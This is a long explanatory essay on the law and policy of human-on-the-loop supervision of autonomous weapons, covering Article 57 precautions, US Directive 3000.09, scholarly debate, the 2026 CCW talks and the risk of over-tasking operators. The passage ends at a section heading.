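# Human-on-the-loop supervision of autonomous weapons and the legal risk of over-tasking the operator

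## What a person on the loop does, and what the law asks of an attacker

An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have fielded such systems for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles and rockets that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. With nearly all of these systems, a person, called the supervisor or supervising operator, watches the weapon and can stop it. Military writers say this person is "on the loop". The loop is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking it.

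The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, requires anyone who attacks to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. It has no rule specifically for supervisors, but a military that lets a weapon select its own targets will often cite the supervisor as one of those precautions. Whether the supervisor can do that job depends on time and attention as much as on law.

### One engagement, three positions

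Suppose a commander sends an armed drone over ten kilometres of farmland to destroy the enemy's mobile rocket launchers. Software on the drone compares sensor readings with a stored profile of a launcher, covering its length, axle spacing and engine heat. It finds a match under a row of poplars and makes a nomination, meaning it determines that this vehicle is a target it will engage. The vehicle is a farmer's lorry carrying irrigation pipes. A remote operator has the picture from the drone on her screen but is looking at something else.

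If she is in the loop, the drone cannot fire until she approves. She does not answer its request, so the drone circles until the lorry drives away. The same inattention would have let a real launcher escape.

If she is on the loop, the same nomination appears with a countdown of, say, fifteen seconds. This is her intervention window, the time in which a countermand (an order that cancels or suspends the engagement) still works. She does not answer, so when the countdown ends, the drone fires and kills the farmer.

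A drone with no human in or on the loop has no operator. It fires as soon as the match is good enough, so the commander can protect the farmer only before launch, when choosing the area, the hour and the target profile.

So if the operator does not respond, a weapon with a person in the loop holds its fire, while a weapon with a person on the loop attacks. The second weapon attacks whether the supervisor studied the picture and agreed, was reading another alert, or lost her radio link to enemy jamming two minutes earlier. Overloading an operator in the loop slows the attack down, but when the overloaded operator is on the loop, the attack goes ahead at full speed without her check, and the record may look no different from that of a strike she reviewed with care.

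### Where the labels come from

The three labels reached the legal debate through *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The report presented the division as already in common use. It sorted robotic weapons into those that select targets and deliver force only on a human command, those that do so under an operator who can override them, and those that do so with no human input.

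Two days later the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its first policy on the subject, which used its own terms. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched the two sets of terms roughly as follows.

| Position of the person | What the weapon needs before it fires | If the person does nothing | US term |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A person's approval or order | It holds fire | Semi-autonomous |
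| On the loop | Nothing, once active | It fires | Human-supervised autonomous (since 2023, operator-supervised) |
| Out of the loop | Nothing, once active | It fires, and nobody is there to stop it | Autonomous |

The match is loose. In American usage, "autonomous weapon system" includes both supervised and unsupervised weapons, so an official who calls a weapon autonomous has not said whether a person is watching it. "Semi-autonomous" also covers much more than weapons whose operator approves each shot. It includes fire-and-forget missiles, which guide themselves to a target the pilot picked, and weapons released against a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but not against a whole class, such as every tank of a given model.

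The boundary of that category is hard to draw in practice. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a mid-2026 essay on the national security law site Just Security, describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is doubtful that a person selected those targets in any useful sense, and the directive does not settle the question.

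The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defines a human-supervised system as one designed to give operators the ability to intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails. This definition concerns design, so a weapon can meet it when approved and still be used in war under a supervisor who has too little time, or too many other weapons to watch, to use that ability.

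The department reissued the directive in 2023 and replaced "human-supervised" with "operator-supervised". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the word "human" had also gone from the definition of an autonomous weapon. The new text defines an operator as a person, so the change matters less than it may seem. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline has passed, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current.

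### What the labels leave out

The labels are popular because they express in a few words how human activity relates to an automated process, as DiNapoli (2026) acknowledges in *The End of the Loop*, a law article on human control of military AI. But they give only a person's position and leave out what that person can see, understand or do in the time available.

A person can be fully in the loop and still be badly informed. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes commanding a platoon of US Army Rangers twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers with high-powered scopes reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave the order to fire, the fire went to the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. No machine selected the target, and every human check was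 in place. Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them, at least in close ground combat. The story equally supports the more modest point that a human decision is only as good as the information behind it, and the person on the loop usually has less information than a platoon leader on the ground.

*Losing Humanity* counted a weapon with a person on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that it was in effect an out-of-the-loop weapon. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured developing autonomous weapons, had also written that oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". The two camps disagreed about a ban but agreed that a nominal supervisor is worth little, though neither specified how much supervision is enough.

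A machine's label can also change while its hardware stays the same. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, since they can carry out a whole mission while a person watches. Just Security recounts a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator must still make the final call once an Altius has identified a possible target, which puts the operator in the loop. If a commander under pressure later dropped that approval step, the drones would immediately move into a different legal and practical category, perhaps with the same number of people watching the same screens.

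### The supervised systems already in service

People have long supervised autonomous weapons in defence against incoming attacks. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, an article defending the lawfulness of many autonomous weapons, name two American systems already in use for many years: Aegis, which defends ships, and Patriot, a land-based air and missile defence battery that shot down allied aircraft in 2003. They add Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets and can run automatically within limits that its operators program, though the operators can still intervene. Close-in weapon systems are guns or missiles for the last seconds of a ship's defence. The American Phalanx, for example, detects and fires on incoming missiles that fit parameters such as speed and altitude. Active protection systems defend armoured vehicles by intercepting anti-tank rockets and missiles in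 flight.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the law of armed conflict, surveyed current practice in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) and found that militaries generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. They use most of these weapons where civilians are absent, or put up barriers to keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and an operator who can intervene watches almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception. A victim also sets off a mine's sensor without anyone approving the explosion, but armies have used mines with far fewer restrictions, and the resulting harm led to treaties against them.

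An incoming missile is a simple target, both legally and technically. It is military by nature and stays that way, whereas a lorry can change between civilian and military depending on how people are using it. Ramos makes a related point about sensors, which have little to confuse them in the open sky but much more on a war-torn street, where a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

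This limits what anyone can infer from the record of the older systems. Where supervision of a ship's guns has worked, it has worked partly because the sea around the ship was empty and the target profile was narrow, so the supervisor had few civilians to protect and few ambiguous cases to catch. The same person supervising armed drones over farmland would have neither advantage.

American policy makes it easier to approve systems that stay close to the older pattern. Under the 2012 directive, a human-supervised weapon could be approved without special review by senior officials if it defended a manned installation or platform against attacks that were urgent or came in overwhelming numbers, and if it did not select people as targets. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps the exemption but limits it to "materiel" targets (equipment rather than people). It also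 extends the exemption to networked defence, in which the weapon may stand somewhere other than the installation it protects, and to the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Most other autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need. The directive therefore makes an offensive weapon with a person on the loop harder to approve but does not prohibit it.

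The ICRC sees practice moving the same way. It warns that several trends could weaken the present limits: swarms, the use of AI in targeting, a widening range of targets, and "offensive" loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack.

### Why militaries move people from in to on the loop

Schmitt and Thurnher predicted in 2013 that "operational realities" would push the United States to stop keeping a person in the loop for lethal decisions. Their reasons were staffing, jamming and speed. They were arguing for autonomy in general, and these reasons do not all apply equally to a weapon that a person still supervises.

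The plainest argument for on-the-loop control is staffing. A drone that people fly and fire by remote control needs pilots, weapon operators, technicians and intelligence analysts, and one estimate that Schmitt and Thurnher cite puts the crew of a single Predator at 55 or more. The more a system does for itself, the fewer people it needs. Most of the saving comes from having one person supervise ten drones instead of one. Anduril, for example, describes "teams of low-cost autonomous systems" under the command of one operator. Giving one person many drones to watch is therefore both how on-the-loop control saves staff and the main cause of overloaded supervisors.

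The second reason is that an on-the-loop weapon can keep fighting when an enemy jams or hacks its radio link to the operator, whereas an in-the-loop weapon cannot fire because no approval can reach it. But an order to stop travels over the same link, so the supervisor of a jammed weapon cannot stop it from firing. Jamming is therefore more a reason to have no one on the loop, or to have the weapon hold fire when the link fails, than a reason for supervision.

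Schmitt and Thurnher expected fighting to reach a tempo that human operators could not match, and they argued that a force without fully autonomous weapons would always be slower to act than an enemy who had them. Missile defence supports their view, because a ship's crew may have seconds to respond to a whole salvo. A person can sometimes veto faster than approve, since most nominations need no response. But to stop a wrong shot, a supervisor still has to look at the target and recognise the mistake. That takes about as long under a veto system as under an approval system, so a fight that is too fast for approval may well be too fast for a considered veto.

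Schmitt and Thurnher wrote that the only substantive difference between supervised and fully autonomous systems is that a person who can override the supervised ones "carefully monitors" them. If they are right, the difference disappears when the monitoring is no longer careful. All three of their reasons make careful monitoring harder.

### Distinction and proportionality

The law of armed conflict places obligations on people. According to the ICRC, software can carry out technical tasks, but human commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful, and they are accountable for the result. The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and governs wars between states. Under Article 49, any violent act against the enemy counts as an attack, even if it is committed in defence. The rules on attacks therefore cover a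 burst from a ship's defensive gun.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers are protected once they surrender or are left defenceless by wounds. Applying these rules requires judgements about context, and the relevant facts can change within seconds.

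Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the attacker should expect incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose the vehicle under the poplars is a real launcher but stands against the wall of a farmhouse with a family inside. Proportionality may still forbid the attack even though distinction permits it. The law has no formula for weighing the harm to the family against the value of destroying the launcher. The decision is judged on what the attacker should have expected beforehand, so civilian deaths do not in themselves prove a breach, and a reckless decision is not excused because nobody was hurt.

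In the case of the farmer's lorry, nobody meant to attack a civilian object. Most military lawyers think that an honest and reasonable mistake about a target does not by itself breach the principle of distinction. Whether the mistake was reasonable depends largely on the steps the attacker took to avoid it, which Article 57 covers.

### Article 57, rule by rule

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, titled "Precautions in attack", opens with a general duty on the parties to take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects in the conduct of military operations. "Military operations" is broader than "attacks", and "constant" means that the duty continues after launch. On an ordinary reading, the duty covers how a unit organises its supervision of an active weapon.

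Paragraph 2(a) then places three duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are military and not specially protected by law, as hospitals are. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also refrain from launching an attack that they may expect to cause excessive civilian harm, which repeats the proportionality rule as an instruction to planners. In the farmland case, the verification duty applies to how well the target profile separates launchers from lorries and whether anyone checks the match. The duty on means and methods covers the choice of drone, warhead, hour and area. It arguably also covers whether a person is in the loop or on it, and how many drones each person watches, because both are part of the method.

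Paragraph 2(b) is the rule closest to the supervisor's work. The attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one, that it enjoys special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Unlike paragraph 2(a), this provision does not confine the duty to planners and deciders, so the duty can fall on whoever is carrying out the attack. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it stated its understanding that the duty extends only to those with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend. A person on the loop has the authority by definition, but may lack the practical possibility if the window is fifteen seconds and eleven other drones are nominating targets.

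A fact "becomes apparent" only to someone who is looking, so a military that arranged for nobody to look would seldom have to cancel an attack. Lawyers disagree about whether the law therefore requires that somebody be able to countermand the weapon. The other rules at least limit this loophole, because the duties of constant care and feasible verification require the military to look.

Paragraph 2(c) requires the attacker to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect the civilian population, unless circumstances do not permit it. Paragraph 3 requires an attacker who can choose between several military objectives offering a similar advantage to pick the one that can be attacked with the least danger to civilians. Commanders make most of these decisions before the weapon is active, but a weapon that selects among several launchers in effect makes the paragraph 3 choice using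 the ranking its programmers gave it. Paragraph 4 requires each party to take "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea and in the air. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol describes this as slightly less demanding than "all feasible precautions". The last paragraph says that nothing in the article authorises an attack on civilians.

All of these duties apply to an attack, but it is not obvious when an autonomous weapon's attack begins. The ICRC argues that each occasion on which the weapon selects and engages a target is a separate attack, and that each begins when a person activates the weapon. On this view, users must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period in which it is active. The ICRC concedes that views differ. Its reasoning, that people can make legal assessments only before activation, fits an unsupervised weapon better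 than a supervised one, whose supervisor can still judge a target after launch. For supervised weapons, the sensible reading is that the burden falls on the commander at activation and on the supervisor for as long as the attack can still be stopped.

### What "feasible" means, and whom the rules bind

Two of the planners' duties depend on the word "feasible", which the Protocol does not define. States have supplied their own definitions, and the one usually cited is in the UK's statement on ratification. It treats a precaution as feasible if it is "practicable or practically possible" in the "circumstances ruling at the time", which cover military needs as well as humanitarian concerns. The UK added that commanders have to base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A later weapons treaty, the 1996 amended protocol on mines and booby-traps, uses almost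 the same definition.

The standard does not require an attacker to do everything physically possible. The attacker may weigh the danger to its own troops and the urgency of the mission, and a court may not judge the decision with hindsight. But humanitarian considerations also count, so inconvenience alone does not make a precaution infeasible. The definition leaves open whether "circumstances ruling at the time" include every result of the attacker's own staffing decisions. If they do, a military could make precautions infeasible by planning badly. For example, one operator supervising twelve drones may be unable to look carefully at each nomination at the moment of the strike, but the commander made that assignment the day before, when a second operator may have been available.

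More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, which binds them in wars with one another. The United States and Israel, whose weapons include Aegis, Patriot and Iron Dome, are not parties. Most of the same rules still bind them as customary international law, which consists of rules that states follow in practice and accept as law. Schmitt and Thurnher, writing from the US Naval War College, accept that most of the Protocol's rules on attacks reflect custom. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law lists distinction, proportionality and the precautions of Article 57 as customary rules, and treats nearly all of them as binding on both governments and armed groups in civil wars. The 2023 US directive also requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Treaty membership still matters for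 the exact wording of the rules and for declarations such as the UK's, but states outside the treaty must also take precautions.

### Over-tasking

The 2012 directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and its successor kept the phrase. In its 2013 review, Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons could meet that standard. Neither the directive nor Article 57 specifies how many weapons one operator may supervise.

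Over-tasking means giving a supervisor more systems or duties than they can supervise effectively. An attacker who relies on a supervisor to catch the weapon's mistakes has taken a real precaution only if the supervisor has the time and attention to catch them. Each additional system takes up some of that attention, and every weapon fires unless the supervisor intervenes. At some number of systems, which varies with the weapon and the surroundings, the supervisor can no longer stop the strikes that the law requires someone to stop.

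## Deciding when the supervisor must be able to countermand the weapon

No treaty explicitly requires an autonomous weapon to have a supervisor. Lawyers who think the law requires one must derive the requirement from rules that states wrote with human attackers in mind. They usually start from the duty in Article 57 to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A supervisor who can countermand the weapon can clearly perform that duty, but it is much less clear whether the duty requires a military to have one.

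### Does the duty to cancel require the power to cancel?

Under the Protocol, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended", but the text does not specify who must do this. One reading is that the duty binds the state as a whole, so a state that launches a weapon it cannot stop has made itself unable to comply. Another is that the duty binds only people who could stop the attack, so someone who never had the means has not breached it. The UK took this narrower view when it ratified the Protocol.

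Long practice favours the narrower view. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, gives missile and field cannon fire as examples of attacks that nobody can cancel after launch. He quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who trace the problem back to the first rock thrown in anger. If the duty to cancel always required a power of recall, most artillery would be unlawful, and states do not accept that. On Jensen's account, until the moment of launch, the person directing an attack must keep applying the law and call the attack off if the facts change.

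Jensen writes that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, based on evidence they either receive from outside or gather themselves. He treats this as partly a design requirement, which states should test when they review the legality of a new weapon. He does not explain why a loitering munition needs this ability when a shell does not.

The most likely explanation is how much remains undecided at launch. A pilot who fires a fire-and-forget missile has already picked the target, and the missile usually arrives within a minute or so. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, still fits this pattern, though less closely. According to Just Security, operators selected the target groups on their screens, and the drones could carry on and strike even after losing the radio link. A bomber on a military airfield will almost certainly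 still be a lawful target a few minutes later. The Israeli Harpy NG, by contrast, hunts for radars and can stay in the air for up to nine hours, according to a description that Jensen cites. When it takes off, nobody has picked a particular radar for it to strike.

Time also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that an event that would make a strike unlawful, such as a family setting up camp beside the target, has a 2% chance of occurring in each hour. Over a one-minute flight, the chance is about 0.03%. Over nine hours, it is 1 − 0.98^9, or about 17%. An attacker can reasonably ignore a 0.03% chance, but not a 17% chance.

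So the duty to cancel cannot by itself establish that a weapon needs a supervisor. The stronger argument rests on the planners' duties to verify targets and to take feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack. If planners cannot settle the legal questions before activation, they must not attack unless they arrange for someone, or perhaps something, to settle them later, and a supervisor's power to countermand the weapon is one such arrangement.

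The duty to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons also limits a military's freedom to give up a countermand. Suppose a depot holds two versions of a munition, and only one has a radio link that lets an operator call it off. If the link would work over the target area, a planner who picks the other version for a mission over inhabited farmland will struggle to say that they took all feasible precautions. If the enemy is jamming every frequency, the link may add nothing. Because the duty depends on what was available and useful, artillery remains lawful even though no one can call off a shell once it is fired.

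### Finishing the precautions before launch

*The Law of Targeting* (2012), by William Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, makes the best-known argument for taking the precautions required by Article 57 in advance. An autonomous weapon may be unable to take them while it searches, but planners can sometimes do so beforehand if they know that no civilians will be in the search area while the weapon is active, as may be the case in remote desert or open sea. If planners cannot establish this, and nobody can take the precautions later, the mission is unlawful.

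The argument is useful because it turns a dispute about machines into a factual question about a place and a period of time. It also fits how militaries used older supervised weapons, which was mostly where there were few civilians. A mission with an effective supervisor would presumably fall outside Boothby's unlawful category, since a person would be taking precautions during the attack.

But even where there are no civilians, soldiers can surrender, and a medical unit can set up its tents next to a radar. Planning also goes out of date. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, holds that constant care requires awareness of the situation throughout an operation, not only during preparation. Jensen, who belonged to the expert group, quotes this with approval. He also repeats the manual's example of an operator who watches a target network while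 the attackers await permission to begin, and who must report any material change. Although that example ends at launch, the general statement applies to the whole operation. If the general statement is right, planners who finish their precautions at launch still need, as far as feasible, some way to learn that they were wrong.

Read strictly, Boothby's test is also more demanding than the proportionality rule, which permits some expected civilian harm. Suppose planners know that about six civilian cars an hour cross a bridge at night. Before launch, they can weigh the likely deaths against the value of destroying the bridge, whether or not a person will watch the weapon afterwards. They need a reliable forecast, which is easiest to make for an empty area but possible for others.

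### Does the analyst have to be human?

Boothby's argument leaves open whether a person or a machine may take the precautions that planners could not finish. The ICRC assigns this task to people. A 2019 ICRC paper on artificial intelligence, which Jensen quotes, requires that the design and use of AI systems in attacks "enable combatants to make these judgements", meaning the context-specific judgements about distinction, proportionality and precautions.

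The ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons dealt with supervision directly. It recommended new rules to ensure "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation", together with limits on how and where militaries use the weapons. The ICRC recommended this as part of a future treaty, which suggests that existing law does not clearly require a countermand for every weapon. (The ICRC could fairly answer that states often write a treaty to spell out what the law already implies.)

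Jensen argues the opposite. He reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis, but not necessarily by a human, so a machine that does the analysis as well as a person or better would satisfy the law. For weapons that use AI, he would change the standard from the "best application humanly possible" to the "best application possible". In support, he cites Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, who said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of following the law of war but should not be "an end in itself". He also cites the Japanese law professor Masahiro Kurosaki, who regards the human-centred approach as a product of history that could change.

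The most concrete support comes from an example by the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot flies to bomb an enemy position hidden by bad weather. The pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system, and never gathers intelligence on the target or analyses the law. Such attacks are routine, and Jensen takes them to show that the person who delivers the weapon need not do the analysis.

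That is true, but the example supports machine judgement less than it first appears to. A targeting cell that included a lawyer had analysed the target before the pilot took off. The example shows that the last person in the chain can rely on the work of people before them, but it doesn't show that the chain needs no people.

Jensen answers the criticism that autonomous weapons leave nobody accountable by arguing that Article 57 places duties on "those who plan or decide", a phrase that covers far more people than whoever pulls the trigger. The drafting history supports him. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland objected that the phrase might burden junior personnel with responsibilities that belonged to senior officers, but a large majority wanted one provision for all situations, including close combat. Yet if commanders carry the duty, they need good grounds for believing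 that the machine will do the analysis properly, and they cannot meet the duty just by showing that no treaty forbids machine analysis.

The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen quotes, points out that legal terms such as "excessive" are vague partly on purpose, to leave room for context and later challenge. A system that learns from labelled examples needs precise labels, and in this area they barely exist. Jensen answers that a technical limitation is not a legal prohibition, and that the review of each new weapon should test whether the weapon can apply the rules. But reviewers cannot grade a machine's proportionality decisions without an agreed set of right answers, and military lawyers often disagree about hard cases.

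Jensen assumed in 2020 that technology was incapable of human-like judgement. AI has become far more capable since then, so nobody should treat that assumption as permanent. But general advances in AI are weak evidence of what the software on a particular munition can do, since it may run on a small processor with one camera and no data on who lives in the house below. Until a military has tested that software on the judgements it will have to make, Jensen's own argument does not justify doing without people. In practice, he and the ICRC would often reach the same decision about a weapon today, but they would disagree about a machine that had passed the tests.

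### Working back from the duties people already have

A middle course is to ask what people need in order to do what the law already requires of them, without settling whether machines can judge. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, starts from the fact that the law of armed conflict places duties on people but does not fix any type or degree of human intervention. Those people must therefore be able to intervene enough to meet the obligations they would normally bear in the operation. To do so, they need enough information about the attack, the weapon's behaviour and its surroundings, and enough ability to adjust what the weapon does as circumstances change.

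McFarland admits that this requirement is hard to quantify. Some treaty provisions suggest a very high standard, yet states tolerate missiles that nobody can steer in flight and mines that lie unattended for long periods. He proposes treating the requirement as risk management, in which the responsible person watches for and responds to developments that would unacceptably raise the risk of a violation. Three risks are largely specific to autonomous weapons: complex control software can behave unexpectedly, automated systems tend to fail in situations their developers did not plan for, and a fault can continue if nobody can step in.

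The argument seems circular at first, because if only people who can cancel an attack have a duty to cancel it, a person without that ability already meets every obligation they bear, and no minimum remains. The word "normally" offers a way to avoid this, because it suggests comparing the autonomous weapon with the weapon or person it replaces. A pilot circling over a village can break off when children appear. An attacker who replaces that pilot with a loitering munition that has no link loses this ability, while one who replaces an artillery barrage with the same munition loses nothing and may gain accuracy.

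McFarland's summary does not spell out this comparison, and an attacker can skew it by choosing a favorable baseline. A commander who would never have shelled the village cannot sensibly justify the munition by comparing it with shells. The baseline should be what the unit would have used if the munition had not existed, but outsiders will often be unable to check this.

### What governments require

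American policy is close to Jensen's position but adds safeguards that the law does not spell out. The latest version of Directive 3000.09 known to be in force dates from 25 January 2023. An official quoted at the time by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, called it "a clarification, not a major change" from the 2012 original. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, as The Cove, a professional development site of the Australian Army, points out.

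"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it had deliberately left the phrase vague because the right level depends on the environment. A 2018 American working paper distinguished human judgment over the use of force from manual control of the weapon. Commanders can exercise that judgment when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without anyone having to watch each engagement.

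The directive includes a partial substitute for a supervisor. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If they cannot, they must end the engagement or seek further operator input. This protects against a munition that strays across a border, but it does not protect a farmer whose lorry matches the target profile inside the approved area and period.

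The presidential memorandum that ordered a rewrite is dated 5 June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, so the new text was due by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. The memorandum addresses a "Secretary of War" because the Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a secondary title since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains.

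The White House memorandum requires that AI technologies adopted for national security be "controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". The new directive must be consistent with this requirement. The definition has received little attention in the debate over supervision. Read literally, it comes closer to requiring a countermand for AI-enabled weapons than "appropriate levels of human judgment" did. But "as needed" is open to interpretation, and corrective action could mean fixing the software after the mission. The requirement also might not cover an older radar-hunting weapon that follows simple rules, because such a weapon might not count as AI.

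The political pressure, however, is against requiring a human override. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic, an American AI company, after it refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association called the measures unprecedented.

In statements from 2019 that Jensen quotes, the UK argued that human control comes from the cumulative effect of safeguards in development and operation, and that direct human involvement in every detailed action "may not be practical or desirable". Its 2022 policy on defence AI rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", which can be real-time supervision or limits set in advance. So the UK, like the United States, accepts that in some contexts a weapon can lawfully operate with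 no one able to stop it.

China comes closest to making the ability to stop a weapon part of the definition of an acceptable one. Its 2022 working paper for the United Nations talks described acceptable autonomous weapons as those that are always under human control and that people can suspend at any time. It listed five characteristics of unacceptable weapons: lethality, a complete absence of human control throughout the mission, no way for anyone to terminate them once they have started, indiscriminate effects, and the ability to learn and expand their functions beyond human expectations. The paper appears to require all five. If so, a lethal munition that no one can recall would not count as unacceptable unless it could also learn and expand its functions in this way. It would not count as acceptable either, and the paper does not define a category for weapons that fit neither description.

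Other governments have taken firmer positions in principle. Greece and Germany said at the same talks in 2019 that the law of armed conflict requires a degree of human control in selecting and engaging targets. But the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, in work that Jensen cites, observed that there is little clarity about what that control consists of. It could be a commander's rules of engagement, an order for one attack or the operator's handling of the weapon.

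### The treaty talks after November 2026

States have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its members act by consensus, so one objector can block a decision. An expert group has drafted text for an agreement on autonomous weapons. A May 2025 version called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines American and British terms. A commander could not determine from that phrase alone whether a supervisor must be able to countermand a given munition.

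Hopes for a mandate to negotiate a treaty rested on the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. Before the talks, scheduled for 16 to 20 November, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* whether they would be another missed opportunity. The conference ended on Saturday 21 November without a mandate. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, kept the 128 member states from authorising formal treaty negotiations. The states instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until the drafting is done.

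Among the objectors, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it, JURIST reports.

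Views of the result also differ. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the result less favourably than Thöni did. Both descriptions are defensible, because the expert group now has an instrument to draft and a majority of states want it to be binding, but the states most likely to field these weapons in large numbers have kept their veto over its form.

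Unless states change their plans, the CCW will not produce a new rule on countermands before the end of 2028, and even then a voluntary framework would not bind anyone. For someone planning a mission now, the requirement still has to come from Article 57, its customary equivalent and national policy.

### Three questions before activation

The arguments above agree on more than their authors' conclusions suggest. All of them allow for legal work done in advance, and all of them become more demanding as the facts become harder to predict. A planner can put them into practice with three questions:

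1. Can people make the necessary legal judgements before activation?
2. Will those judgements stay valid until the last engagement the weapon could make?
3. If the answer to either question is no, who can stop the weapon?

To answer the first question, the planner has to consider everything in the area that the weapon might attack, not only the intended target. For the drone that hunts rocket launchers over farmland, this includes lorries carrying irrigation pipes. The planner then asks whether each of these objects would be a lawful target, how often the weapon makes mistakes, and whether the civilian harm from a strike in the worst plausible spot would be excessive. If the answers depend on facts that nobody can know until the weapon finds something, planning alone is not enough.

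The second question concerns the last possible engagement, which may come long after the expected one. If a munition will probably find its target in twenty minutes but can fly for nine hours, the planner's judgement must hold for all nine hours. The planner should ask what could change in that time and how quickly. Civilians may move in, soldiers may surrender, or the two sides may agree a ceasefire. If the judgement would not hold for the whole active period, it may hold for a shorter one, and the only drawback of shortening the period is fewer chances to find a target.

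The answer to the third question must name a person. To stop the weapon, that person must be able to learn about the change, have authority to act on it and have a command that reaches the weapon. Jensen would also accept a weapon that detects the change and stops itself. That can work for simple changes, such as a radar moving outside a permitted zone. It is much less convincing when the weapon has misread the scene, because the same sensors and software would have to detect the error.

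The kind of stop the supervisor needs depends on what is in doubt. When the facts change slowly and affect the whole mission, as with a ceasefire or a column of refugees walking towards the area, a single order to recall or shut down the weapon is enough. When the doubt concerns each target separately, the supervisor needs to be able to cancel individual engagements. If nearly every target requires a fresh legal judgement, on-the-loop supervision may not be enough, because the weapon will attack unless the supervisor intervenes. The planner should then require approval before each strike or choose another weapon.

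If no one can stop the weapon, the planner must narrow the mission until the answer to each of the first two questions is yes, or cancel it.

### The desert, the ship and the town

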